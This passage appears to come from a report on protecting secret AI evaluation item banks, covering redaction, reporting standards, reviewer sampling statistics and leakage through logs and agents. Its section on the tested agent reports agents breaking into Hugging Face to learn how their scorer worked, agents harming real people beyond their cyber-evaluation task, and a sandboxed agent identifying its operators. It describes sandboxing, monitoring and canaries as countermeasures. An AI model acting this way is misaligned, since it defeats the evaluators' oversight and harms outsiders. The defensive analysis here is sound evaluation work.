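Evaluators usually test a commercial model by sending it the questions through an API, and the provider may log each request and reply. The evaluator does not send the answer key, but if the model answers item 212 correctly, the log will still contain the method, though it will not be marked as correct.

A large evaluation leaves many such records. For *BioTIER*, SecureBio ran all 542 prompts ten times on each of 52 models, for a total of 281,840 requests. About 207,000 of these used prompts from the two restricted sets. Three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then judged most of the replies, which were given to them together with the questions. One company's model could therefore receive a dangerous answer written by another company's model.

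*BioDisclose* avoided this second exposure for its main results by marking with a rule-based program. The program agreed with the human graders 91% of the time, and most of its mistakes were between neighbouring grades. For items as sensitive as item 212, running such a program on the evaluator's own computer may be preferable to using a somewhat more accurate judge on someone else's.

The usual safeguard, a no-retention agreement with the provider, has to cover the models that grade the replies as well as the one under test. Providers may hesitate to agree, because an evaluator's questions look like an attacker's, which are the requests they most want to keep for investigating misuse. The parties could compromise by keeping flagged requests for a few days in a separate store that only a few named staff can open.

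The evaluator usually cannot verify that a provider has deleted the test questions. With an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, the evaluator can avoid this problem by running the test on an offline computer. A company will not normally hand over the weights of a closed model, so the evaluator must rely on the company's promise to delete the questions or on technical protections such as enclaves, which hide the questions from the machine's operator.

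### The tested agent

An AI agent with internet access can also leak a test item. It might enter the text of item 212 into a search engine, post it on a forum while asking for help, or save it in a file that a later agent reads. It might also look for the answer key. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how their scorer worked.

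The simplest precaution is to keep the answer key and the scorer away from the agent. The evaluator puts the question in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent works. The agent writes its answer to a file and the sandbox closes. Another computer then collects the file and marks it. If the agent never needs to contact the scorer, the evaluator can block the connection between them.

Isolation is difficult in practice. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. None of this information was a test item, but an agent that can work out what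 an evaluator has been doing might also find traces of earlier tests.

AISI tightened its controls later that year after agents in a cyber evaluation caused real-world harm. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. In a small number of runs, they went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), posted on 1 October, reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then restricted internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. After this first phase of work, the institute could resume most evaluations.

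AISI made these changes to prevent agents from harming outsiders, but the first two should also protect test material. An agent with fewer connections has fewer places to send a question, and a person or program watching the run can stop it when the agent starts looking for the scorer. Limiting connections also makes the test less realistic. A burglar's assistant would normally be able to search the web, so an agent that can't may do worse on item 212 than it would in real life. An evaluator can reduce this difference by supplying a stored collection of web pages for the agent to search offline.

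American agencies made similar recommendations on 16 October, in voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance recommends giving agents access only to the information, systems and tools they need. Evaluators should allow connections only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway, and where possible should not reuse computing infrastructure between runs. This last measure would stop one agent from leaving item 212 where the next could find it.

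The guidance also suggests placing canaries in the test environment. These are alarms that show when an agent has accessed something it should not, unlike canary strings, which mark test data. For example, an evaluator could place a false answer key in a folder that the agent has no reason to open. If the agent opens the key, or its answer contains the false method, the evaluator knows that the agent was looking for answers.

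The agencies recommend preserving the model's weights and the test environment after an incident, as far as an investigation requires. That environment may contain the items, and investigators from outside the original team may need to read them. The owner should therefore decide in advance who may open the preserved copy, and include that copy in the list of places where the items are stored.

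## Redacting items for public reports

Most people who want to know whether an AI model is dangerous will never qualify for managed access. They have to rely on a public report, which should show what a test measured without helping anyone misuse its items. Redaction means removing or generalising the hazardous parts of an item before showing it to a wider audience. Removing more detail makes an item less useful to someone who wants to misuse it, but also makes it harder for readers to check what the test measured.

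### One item in four versions

The evaluator's engineers and graders work with item 212 in its complete form. Without the rubric, it comes to this:

> *Question.* A Brannock-Vale 7 is locked, its timing drum has stopped between two notches, and you do not have the combination. Explain how to open the door without damaging it. *Answer key.* Enter the last four digits of the serial number from right to left, wait for the click, then turn the handle to the left.

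A reader who knows safes can check whether this method works, whether there is another one, and how hard the question is, but a burglar can follow the answer key to open a safe.

In the second version, placeholders replace the names and most of the method:

> *Question.* A [make of safe] is locked, its [component] has stopped, and you do not have the combination. Explain how to open the door without damaging it. *Answer key.* In this state, the lock accepts [a number] in place of the combination. [Remaining steps removed, about 20 words.]

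Readers can still see that the question asks for a method and requires detailed knowledge of one product, but they can't tell whether the answer key is right. A burglar learns that some safe accepts a second number when one of its parts stops. If he knows which safes have a part that can stop, he may be able to guess the make. Deleting the first sentence of the answer key would remove most of this information.

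Removing names is not always enough. If the evaluator had deleted "Brannock-Vale 7" and "timing drum" but left in the serial number, a burglar could try the method on every safe he found. It is better to start by removing what an attacker would find hardest to discover, which in item 212 is the use of the serial number.

The third version only describes the topic:

> This item is an open-ended question about opening a commercial safe without its combination or damaging it. The rubric has four points, and a pass requires all four.

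The description shows that the item is relevant to burglary and strictly marked, but not how difficult it is, since the same description would fit a question whose answer is in the owner's manual. A burglar learns from it only that someone thinks such a safe can be opened, which he probably already assumed.

The last version is a statistic:

> Item 212: the model passed in 3 of 10 attempts. Of 12 locksmiths, 2 passed.

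The item seems to be hard for people, and the model did at least as well as the locksmiths, although the numbers are too small to show that it is better. Readers can't tell what the question was about. But the statistic could help a burglar who knows which model the evaluator tested and that the test was about safes. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The burglar would still have to find out which answer was correct, perhaps by trying them all on a safe.

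Redacting an item differently in different reports can reveal the hidden details. If one report hides only the safe's name and another hides only the drum's, a burglar who reads both learns both names. The evaluator should therefore redact each item once and use the same version everywhere. The evaluator must also replace the original words in the file with placeholders, because text under a black box may still be there to copy.

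### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 guidance on biological evaluations covers whole reports. It sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers:

| Tier | Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, general methods, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis |
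| 3 | The few parties who need it to manage the risk, such as the model's developer | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private datasets |

A public report on a benchmark should include one example question with any hazardous details removed, such as the name of a virus. For the safe test, that would be something like the second version of item 212. The guidance does not include a redacted question, so evaluators have to decide how much to cut. Its only example of a detail to remove, the virus name, suits questions in which the choice of virus is sensitive, but not those in which the procedure is.

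A private item bank belongs in the third tier. The forum would show it only to developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need it for a decision. A footnote makes an exception for evaluators, who may sometimes share their own datasets through trusted networks to help with safety assessments.

The right tier may depend on the results for 8 of the 18 kinds of information, including the sample tasks, the names of the models and the main findings. Even the branch of biology, which a public report would normally mention, can stay private if the results make it sensitive. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, its developer may decide to publish little more than the overall level of risk.

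Deciding case by case what to withhold makes sense for any one report, but readers who see many reports can learn from what is missing. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models could talk a burglar through opening a safe, and that the evaluator withholds details from 90% of the reports on those models and 10% of the reports on the others. Details would then be missing from 180 reports on dangerous models and 80 on harmless ones. A burglar who picked a model at random from those 260 reports would have a 69% chance of finding a dangerous one, compared with 20% if he picked from all 1,000. The evaluator could prevent this by always withholding the same details, but readers would then learn less about the harmless models too.

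### Describing the dataset instead of its contents

The AAIMES Network's advice to evaluators, hosted by the Canadian government, is to share as much as possible and then make exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum has the opposite default and would share information more widely only when highly confident that this is safe. They would probably disagree most about doubtful cases, such as the second version of item 212.

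The network distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developers, who may need detailed findings to fix it. The forum wants a real question with parts removed, while the network prefers a description of how the evaluator built and validated the dataset, perhaps with synthetic examples.

For the safe test, the evaluator might report that two engineers wrote each item, a third answered it without the answer key, and a fourth looked for other ways to open the door. The synthetic example could be about the Tarn 1, the invented training safe. The evaluator could print this example with its complete answer key and rubric, so readers could check all of it.

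However, a good question about the Tarn doesn't prove that the hidden questions are equally good, and neither does a careful process. Three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in at least 16% of them. A redacted real item is at least part of the actual test. An evaluator could publish both, using the synthetic item to show how the marking works and the redacted one to show what is on the test.

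### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed standard, with 28 criteria for how a developer's report should describe a chemical or biological benchmark. The criteria cover the threat behind the test, how the evaluator built and marked it, how testers got the model to perform at its best, the model's scores, a comparison with human performance, and the conclusions. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets in full and half a point for each one it meets only at the minimum level.

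A developer can meet most of these criteria without revealing anything hazardous. It can report the number of items, the answer format, who wrote and checked the key, how often graders disagreed and how uncertain the scores are. If it reported that graders disagreed about a quarter of the replies on the safe test, readers would have reason to suspect an unclear rubric even without seeing it.

One criterion requires an example item with a sample answer. The developer may redact major parts of it as long as the remainder shows how complex the task is. To meet the criterion in full, the report must also say whether the example is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance to the threat. This matters because evaluators will be tempted to publish whichever item is easiest to make safe. If the only published example from the safe bank were about ordering a spare spring, readers might think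 the whole test was about repairs.

McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a redacted item. They black out the pathogen and the property that the question asks about, but leave the list of four things an answer must include. In the sample answer, they replace the protocol with a note that it had four steps and about 600 words. They add that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. A reader can tell that the test requires long, detailed answers, but not whether the sample answer is correct.

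If a detail is too sensitive even for this treatment, the developer can leave it out of the report without losing credit, but must give it to an independent third party, such as an AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. This stops developers from using secrecy as an excuse to tell nobody, but readers then have to trust that the third party examined the material closely.

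STREAM assesses the quality of a report, not of the test it describes, so a developer could score full marks for describing a bad rubric. McCaslin and colleagues intended this, because outsiders can criticise a faulty test only if someone describes it.

### What three developers reported

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, from October 2025, applies STREAM to three reports published that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study counts 23 criteria, apparently because it merges alternatives such as human and automated marking. Sixteen of the criteria were each met at least in part by one or more reports, including 8 that were met in full. No report met the other 7, even in part.

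Individual tests did worse than these totals suggest. The table shows the most criteria that each report met, at least in part, for any one test:

| Report | Criteria met | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Claude 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

None of the reports included an example question, even a redacted one. The study suggests that developers may have worried about revealing something dangerous or contaminating the test. It recommends removing the most sensitive parts of a question, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study, and notes that publishing one question risks far less contamination than publishing a whole benchmark. The reports also lacked full details of how testers drew out the models' abilities, and did not say what results would have led to a different conclusion.

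Only some of the omissions are due to secrecy. All three reports gave results on versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google's report included margins of error but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse. When the study added published expert scores to Google's results, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The experts had answered a harder version of the virology test, so the comparison on that test favors Gemini.

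The o3 report shows how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio, which created the test, later required models to select every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version did not show o3's improvement in the knowledge the test was meant to measure. A developer can report the format and the human scores without publishing any of the questions.

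The study has limits. It covers only three reports, all published before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed the standard. All three authors had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might judge some criteria differently. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, which suggests that others were worse, but they also had the impression that reporting was improving.

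### When a result is itself hazardous

A redacted example can be good evidence for a finding about a model if the finding doesn't depend on the missing words. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on tasks that included designing proteins. Its public report quotes a reply in which the model declined to recommend a design tool for a dangerous purpose and then named several suitable ones. SecureBio replaced the purpose and the tool names with bracketed descriptions.

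Even with the details removed, the quotation shows that a refusal can still contain the answer, though readers have to trust SecureBio that the tools were suitable. The scores show the same problem, since on one task the model stated a refusal in every run and still earned points. But an attacker also learns from the report that a refusal may be worth reading to the end. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the tests, so users of the released model might not see the same replies.

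Some results are dangerous to publish because they reveal a topic on which models disclose too much. SecureBio's refusal benchmark, *BioTIER*, has a group of prompts in its highest-risk set that even the most cautious models often answered. Of the 52 models tested, 36 answered every prompt in the group, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious overall, answered half. The paper calls this group "CA-1" and withholds its subject for safety.

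Naming the subject would create an attention hazard and reveal that almost any model will discuss it. The same could happen with the safecracking test. Reporting that 36 of 52 models answer every question about timing drums would give burglars useful information, even if the report included none of the questions.

Even if a report conceals the subject, attackers learn that there is a widespread gap, and they could look for it by asking models about one dangerous subject after another. SecureBio counted a prompt as answered if the model gave the requested information, correct or not, in at least four of ten attempts. The result therefore shows what models will discuss, not how much their answers would help.

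The secrecy also makes the result harder to interpret. If nearly every model answers questions on a subject, developers may have overlooked a danger, or the experts may have put a fairly harmless subject in the highest-risk set. Only people who qualify for access to the prompts can tell which explanation is right.

It is also unclear when SecureBio could safely reveal the subject. Waiting for a fix, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests, is difficult when the weakness affects models from ten developers. Some of those models have public weights, so people could keep using old copies after a fix. Fixes may also not last: GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% of the prompts in BioTIER's two restricted sets in May 2026 but only 52.3% in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5% over the same period.

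### Two bird flu papers

A dispute in 2011 and 2012 shows what can go wrong when a government recommends redaction before it has a way to share the full text. Two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel, to review the groups' papers before publication.

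In December 2011, the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to omit details from two H5N1 studies. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), from an American infectious-disease news service, calls the request unprecedented. The US biosecurity board, the NSABB, was unanimous that the journals should leave out much of the experimental detail, according to Lab Online's *US biosecurity board speaks out on H5N1 concerns*. The NSABB (2012) later explained that it wanted to warn people about the virus's potential to cause a pandemic while limiting the risk of misuse.

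The plan also required a way to give the complete papers to scientists who needed them. The National Institutes of Health, which had funded the research, said that the government was working on one. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that the journals' editors would not decide until they had seen the details. The editors of *Science* asked for a "written, transparent plan" to supply the missing information to responsible scientists, in a statement reproduced by the science writer Carl Zimmer. About five years earlier, the security scholar John Steinbruner and his collaborators had studied a similar scenario and realised that the government would need such a system, but nobody had built one.

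Export law made the plan even harder to carry out, because withholding part of a paper for security reasons triggers export controls. CTV News reports that these laws would have made it impossible to share the missing data if the journals had redacted the papers. Limited sharing of that data was supposed to make redaction acceptable.

In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization advised full publication. After the researchers revised their papers, the board reviewed them again at the end of March and recommended publishing both. Six members still voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

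The lack of an access system was probably only part of the reason for the reversal. Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that he thought the board now better understood why his work mattered for public health. The revised papers may also have changed some minds. But according to CTV News, one member said after the March meeting that the board would have preferred redaction. Michael Osterholm, a member who objected to the decision, complained that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript". The board again urged the government to create a controlled-access system quickly.

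A year later, the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) listed options for Congress, including federal licences for researchers who conduct such experiments and see the results. It warned that these options might reduce the number and quality of studies.

The board had no way to share the withheld details selectively, so it had to choose between showing them to everyone and showing them to almost nobody. Scientists who track bird flu had a strong reason to want those details, which favoured publication. Few people outside the evaluator's organisation need to see item 212 as urgently, so if its owner published a redacted version without a system for sharing the original, the original would probably stay hidden. Before promising to show complete items to qualified researchers, the owner should therefore decide who will judge their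 requests and find out whether foreign applicants need an export licence.

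## How admitted reviewers check a closed item bank

Outsiders who get to see complete items need something definite to check. "Is this a good test?" is too vague, because a test can go wrong in several ways, and evidence against one fault may be useless against another. Reviewers of the safe test have four questions to answer:

- Are the answer keys correct? For item 212, an engineer can find out by trying the method on a Brannock-Vale 7.
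- Do the items measure the claimed ability? All 400 keys could be right even if most of the questions were about ordering spare springs.
- Was the reported test the one used? The evaluator may have reworded questions, dropped some, or tested a different version of the model.
- Was it scored fairly? A grader may have failed a correct answer because the model put it oddly.

Reviewers can answer the first question by reading the items, which also helps with the second. They need records of the test to answer the third and the model's replies to answer the fourth, so they can't answer either if the owner shows them only the items.

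Ordinary benchmarks show that the last two questions matter. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The following April, the group that runs FrontierMath published its own results for o3, which were lower than OpenAI's, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. A test can also change while keeping its name. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions of ProtocolQA, the biology test about faulty protocols, into open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who missed the change would compare scores from two different versions. Grading can also be hard to check. xAI graded its model Grok 4 on an American mathematics olympiad internally and "without much transparency", according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*.

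### The errors in FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute, launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. It resembles a closed item bank in that outsiders can read only twelve of the problems, although nothing in it is hazardous.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes how Epoch checked its problems. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and checked that the chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics was no more than 1%. Epoch then had a random subsample reviewed again, and about 1 problem in 20 still needed correction.

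In May 2026, Epoch announced that a new review, this time with the help of AI, had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a full human review before it changed any scores, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the changes for the main set, Tiers 1–3, and for the harder Tier 4:

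| Part | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems (42%). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all the models' scores rose while their ranking stayed similar. The old version had therefore understated what the models could do.

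In a dangerous-capability evaluation, an error of this kind is worse than a wrong ranking. If the keys to 42 of 100 questions about the Brannock-Vale 7 safe mark correct answers wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 58. An evaluator who treats 60 as the danger threshold would clear it for release. The evaluator couldn't detect the error from the ranking of models, because the faulty keys would lower all the good models' scores similarly.

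The gap between 1 in 20 and 42% is hard to explain unless the expert reviewers in the first review overlooked many faults. They may have followed the author's solution and found it convincing, as a second engineer might with item 212, instead of working out the answer independently. The gap is only a rough measure of what they missed, because Epoch added the Tier 4 problems as an expansion and the two reviews may have counted errors differently.

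Owners of hazardous item banks could use AI in the same way, but with a commercial model they would have to send the provider each question and its answer key. They could avoid this by running an open-weight model on an offline computer, though it might find fewer mistakes than the best commercial models.

### Biological tests that outsiders cannot interpret

In a review of biological testing that Epoch published in June 2025, Ho and Berg found that many evaluations came without even a few sample questions for readers to see. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The companies described most of their other evaluations so briefly that outsiders could not tell what they tested.

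The main example is a trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4 to measure whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People who had only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's threshold for a significant additional risk was apparently five times that baseline, or 125%. If the highest possible score was 100%, no model could have reached the threshold. The scale may have gone higher, but Anthropic published neither its range nor the rubric.

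Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy about the rubric is probably justified. That justification does not extend to the range of scores, which would not help an attacker. Companies also often omit details of how testers drew out a model's abilities and whether those efforts were sufficient, though these details generally would not help an attacker either. A reviewer inside Anthropic could have quickly cleared up the 125% figure without reading any test items.

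They conclude that outsiders can do little more than trust the companies, which have a motive to test or report too little because a finding of danger brings delays and restrictions. They would trust third parties more, though third parties test less often and may not get new models before release. They criticize what companies disclose, but think Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors and was largely right to tighten its safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

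### Four ways to review a bank

The most direct method is for vetted experts to read complete items on site. They work on the owner's computer and take away only notes that the owner has checked for hazardous details.

No public account from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe outsiders reading a developer's hazardous bank in this way. The nearest case comes from mathematics. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that mathematicians met at Harvard for two days in June 2026 to grade proofs by AI models. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, but some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain. Because the graders were reading the models' answers, their work bears on fair scoring. Reviewing an ordinary proof for a journal takes half a year or more, so the two-day meeting also suggests that an owner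 could get a good deal of expert reading done in a short visit.

A government institute can test the model itself. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, describes this approach. The staff write their own items and run them on developers' models, in some cases before release. Language models mark the replies using experts' rubrics, and the staff calibrate those marks against scores from human experts. The staff practise getting the best out of a model on separate tasks from those in the test. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. The staff follow up worrying results with slower work, such as having experts question the model at length.

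In these tests, the institute's staff see the model and its replies but not the developer's answer keys. If they and the developer both conclude that a model lacks the dangerous capability, the conclusion is stronger, even though neither has read the other's test items. If they disagree, someone has to read both item banks to find out why. UK AISI adds that strong claims should not rest on automated tests alone, and that the science is not mature enough for an institute to certify a model as safe.

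The owner of a bank can also have it checked without showing it to reviewers, by asking a second team to write parallel items from the same specification, which covers the topics, format and intended difficulty. If a model then scores 70% on the owner's items and 45% on the new ones, the owner's items may have leaked into its training data, one set may have errors in its answer key, or the new set may be harder. Giving both sets to the same human experts helps test the last explanation. If they score 50% on each, difficulty is probably not the reason. This method creates a second hazardous bank to protect, and it misses any mistake in the specification because both teams work from it.

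In blind re-answering, an expert answers the question without seeing the key, and the reviewers then compare the expert's answer with the key. This can catch errors that a reader would miss by following the author's reasoning. It works poorly when the questions are very hard. On the Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to the test's makers, as quoted by Ho and Berg. When experts disagree with the key on nearly four out of five questions, their disagreement does little to show which keys are wrong.

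Two experts who independently give the same answer, when it differs from the key, are much better evidence that the key is wrong than one expert who disagrees with it. On a question with four options, two people who guess will agree on a wrong option 3 times in 16. On an open question like item 212, they would hardly ever invent the same wrong method by chance. After both experts have answered, the reviewers can show them the key and ask whether it changes their minds.

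### Drawing 60 items from 400

At two hours an item, reviewers would need 800 hours to read the whole safe bank, but 120 hours to read 60 items. If they draw those 60 at random and find no faults, they can estimate an upper limit on the number of faulty items in the bank.

If D of the 400 items are defective, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains none of them is

P = C(400 − D, 60) / C(400, 60)

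where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 18 defective items, P is just over 5%. With 19, it is 4.2%, and it keeps falling as D rises. A clean sample would therefore be quite a surprise if 19 or more items were defective, and the reviewers can be 95% confident that at most 18 are, or 4.5% of the bank. If they find one defective item among the 60, the limit rises to 28.

Reviewers who mainly want to check a published score should sample from the 100 items the score is based on instead of the whole bank. If they check 60 of those items at random and find no defects, they can be 95% confident that no more than 3 of the 100 are defective.

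All these limits assume that the reviewers recognise every fault they meet. If they miss half the faults and find none in a sample of 60 from the 400 items, the limit is 37 defective items. If they notice only one fault in eight, it is roughly 150. FrontierMath may have been closer to this last case, since the random second reviews found errors in about 5% of problems and the later audit found them in 42%, about eight times as many. Reviewing a larger sample would have made the 5% estimate more precise but hardly more accurate.

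The calculation also fails if the owner chooses the sample. An owner who knows of 100 bad items can pick 60 from the 300 good ones. The reviewers will find nothing wrong, and as far as they can tell, any number of the other 340 items might be defective.

An honest owner can cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. Suppose the owner holds back the 50 most hazardous items, which matter most to the result, and lets the reviewers draw 60 from the other 350. If all 60 are sound, the reviewers can put an upper limit of 15 on the defects among the 350, but all 50 withheld items could be faulty, so the limit for the whole bank is 65.

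A random draw is not enough if the owner can repeat it in private and choose which sample to show. With 40 defective items in the bank, about 1 sample in 960 contains none of them. An owner who makes 1,000 random draws by computer has about a 65% chance of getting at least one such sample. The reviewers should therefore make the draw themselves or be able to verify it, for example with cryptographic methods.

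A hand-picked sample may not represent the full item bank, even when nobody intends to mislead. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 unsolved mathematical problems that Bloom picked from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Every model gets the same problems and budget, so the comparison between models is fair. But GPT-6 Astra's score of 3%, or two problems, is not an estimate of how many of the 652 it could solve, because Bloom did not choose the 68 at random.

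### Statistics that need no items

People who will never see the items can still learn something from figures about them. The table gives the main ones.

| Statistic | What it can show | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between expert graders | Whether people apply the rubric consistently | Whether the rubric is right |
| Human baseline | How people did on the same questions | Whether they were the right people and tried hard |
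| Difficulty, the share of test-takers who pass an item | Whether the items are too easy or too hard to separate models | Why an item is hard |
| Discrimination, how much better strong test-takers do on an item than weak ones | Items whose keys may be faulty | Whether the whole test measures the wrong thing |
| Scores on items the developer has seen and on held-out items | Possible contamination | Faults common to both sets |

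Agreement between graders needs a correction for chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of replies at random will agree 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the graders agree on 85% of the replies, κ is (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.17, which is poor. An evaluator who reported only the 85% would make the grading look more reliable than it is.

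Discrimination comes closest to checking the answer keys from outside. A simple version is the pass rate among the locksmiths with the highest total scores minus the pass rate among those with the lowest. If 9 of the top 12 and 3 of the bottom 12 pass an item, its discrimination is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If only 2 of the top 12 pass but 6 of the bottom 12 do, it is about −0.33. Perhaps the best locksmiths know a method that the key wrongly rejects. The figure does not prove this, and with so few people it could be due to chance, but the owner can use it to decide which item to look at first.

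On very hard tests, discrimination can't help reviewers find wrong answer keys, because an item that nobody passes has zero discrimination whether its key is wrong or the question is too hard for everyone. High discrimination throughout the bank also doesn't guarantee that the items test the dangerous capability. Four hundred questions about ordering springs could separate good locksmiths from bad ones very well without showing whether a model can help a burglar.

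Human baselines depend heavily on whose performance is counted. When teams of people competed on a set of FrontierMath problems, the average team solved 19%, while 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%, which is above the first figure and below the second. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* cautions that the problems were a small and unrepresentative subset, and puts the most informative baseline for the whole benchmark somewhere between 30% and 50%.

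Epoch has also published scores on held-out problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see many of the solutions, so Epoch compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on the held-out ones. In Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out problems. In Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* treats neither difference as statistically significant, and only 20 of the Tier 4 problems were held out. The comparison gives no clear sign that OpenAI's access raised the scores. But Epoch made it before correcting the benchmark, and readers could not have told from the four percentages that two-fifths of the problems had errors.

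An evaluator should usually publish these figures for groups of items, because results for single items could guide an attacker.

### Few reviewers, paid by the owner and bound to silence

A sceptic might say that admitted reviewers add little assurance beyond the owner's own claims. Few people have the expertise to review the items, and export rules exclude some of those who do. The owner may choose the reviewers, pay them and decide whether to invite them back. A confidentiality agreement keeps them from explaining what they found.

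FrontierMath gives this objection some support. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know the details of OpenAI's sponsorship. The agreement had allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the public learned of the funding only when OpenAI announced o3's record score. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open.

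Yet OpenAI's money did not stop Epoch from publishing unwelcome results. Epoch's agreement lets it test any model and publish the scores, and it reported a lower score for o3 than OpenAI had claimed. It also announced that 42% of the problems were faulty, which reflected worse on Epoch than on anyone else. Epoch kept editorial control when Google commissioned a study of its model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Epoch also arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI to make its tests of OpenAI's models more independent.

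These replies are weaker for a hazardous bank. Other people could run o3 on other mathematics tests, so Epoch would have risked being caught if it had published a flattering report. If three reviewers declare that the answer keys to a closed test are correct, hardly anyone can contradict them. The terms of the review therefore matter more. The owner could agree on a fee before the work starts, let a government institute pick the reviewers, and publish the contract with any hazardous details removed.

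Even a few reviewers can check a closed item bank usefully. Three people can read a random sample of 60 items in a week, which is enough to set a useful limit on the faults they are able to see. Publishing a question does not guarantee that somebody will check it. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that FrontierMath's first public sample problem made no sense as stated. The problem's author confirmed that it contained a nonsensical formula, and Epoch fixed it. Apparently nobody had reported the error before, although anyone could read the problem. However, the person who noticed it was an outsider whom no owner had selected, and a small panel with similar training may well share the same blind spots.

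Reviewers can publicly describe their review without revealing the items. STREAM, the reporting standard, already calls for a public statement from any third party that has seen withheld details. Reviewers of the safe test could report that they drew 60 items themselves, spent two hours on each, found four faulty answer keys and saw the owner correct three, none of which would help a burglar. The contract should give reviewers the right to publish such a statement without the owner's approval of its conclusions, and to disclose publicly if the owner refused to show them something they asked for.

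## Cryptographic checks on items that stay hidden

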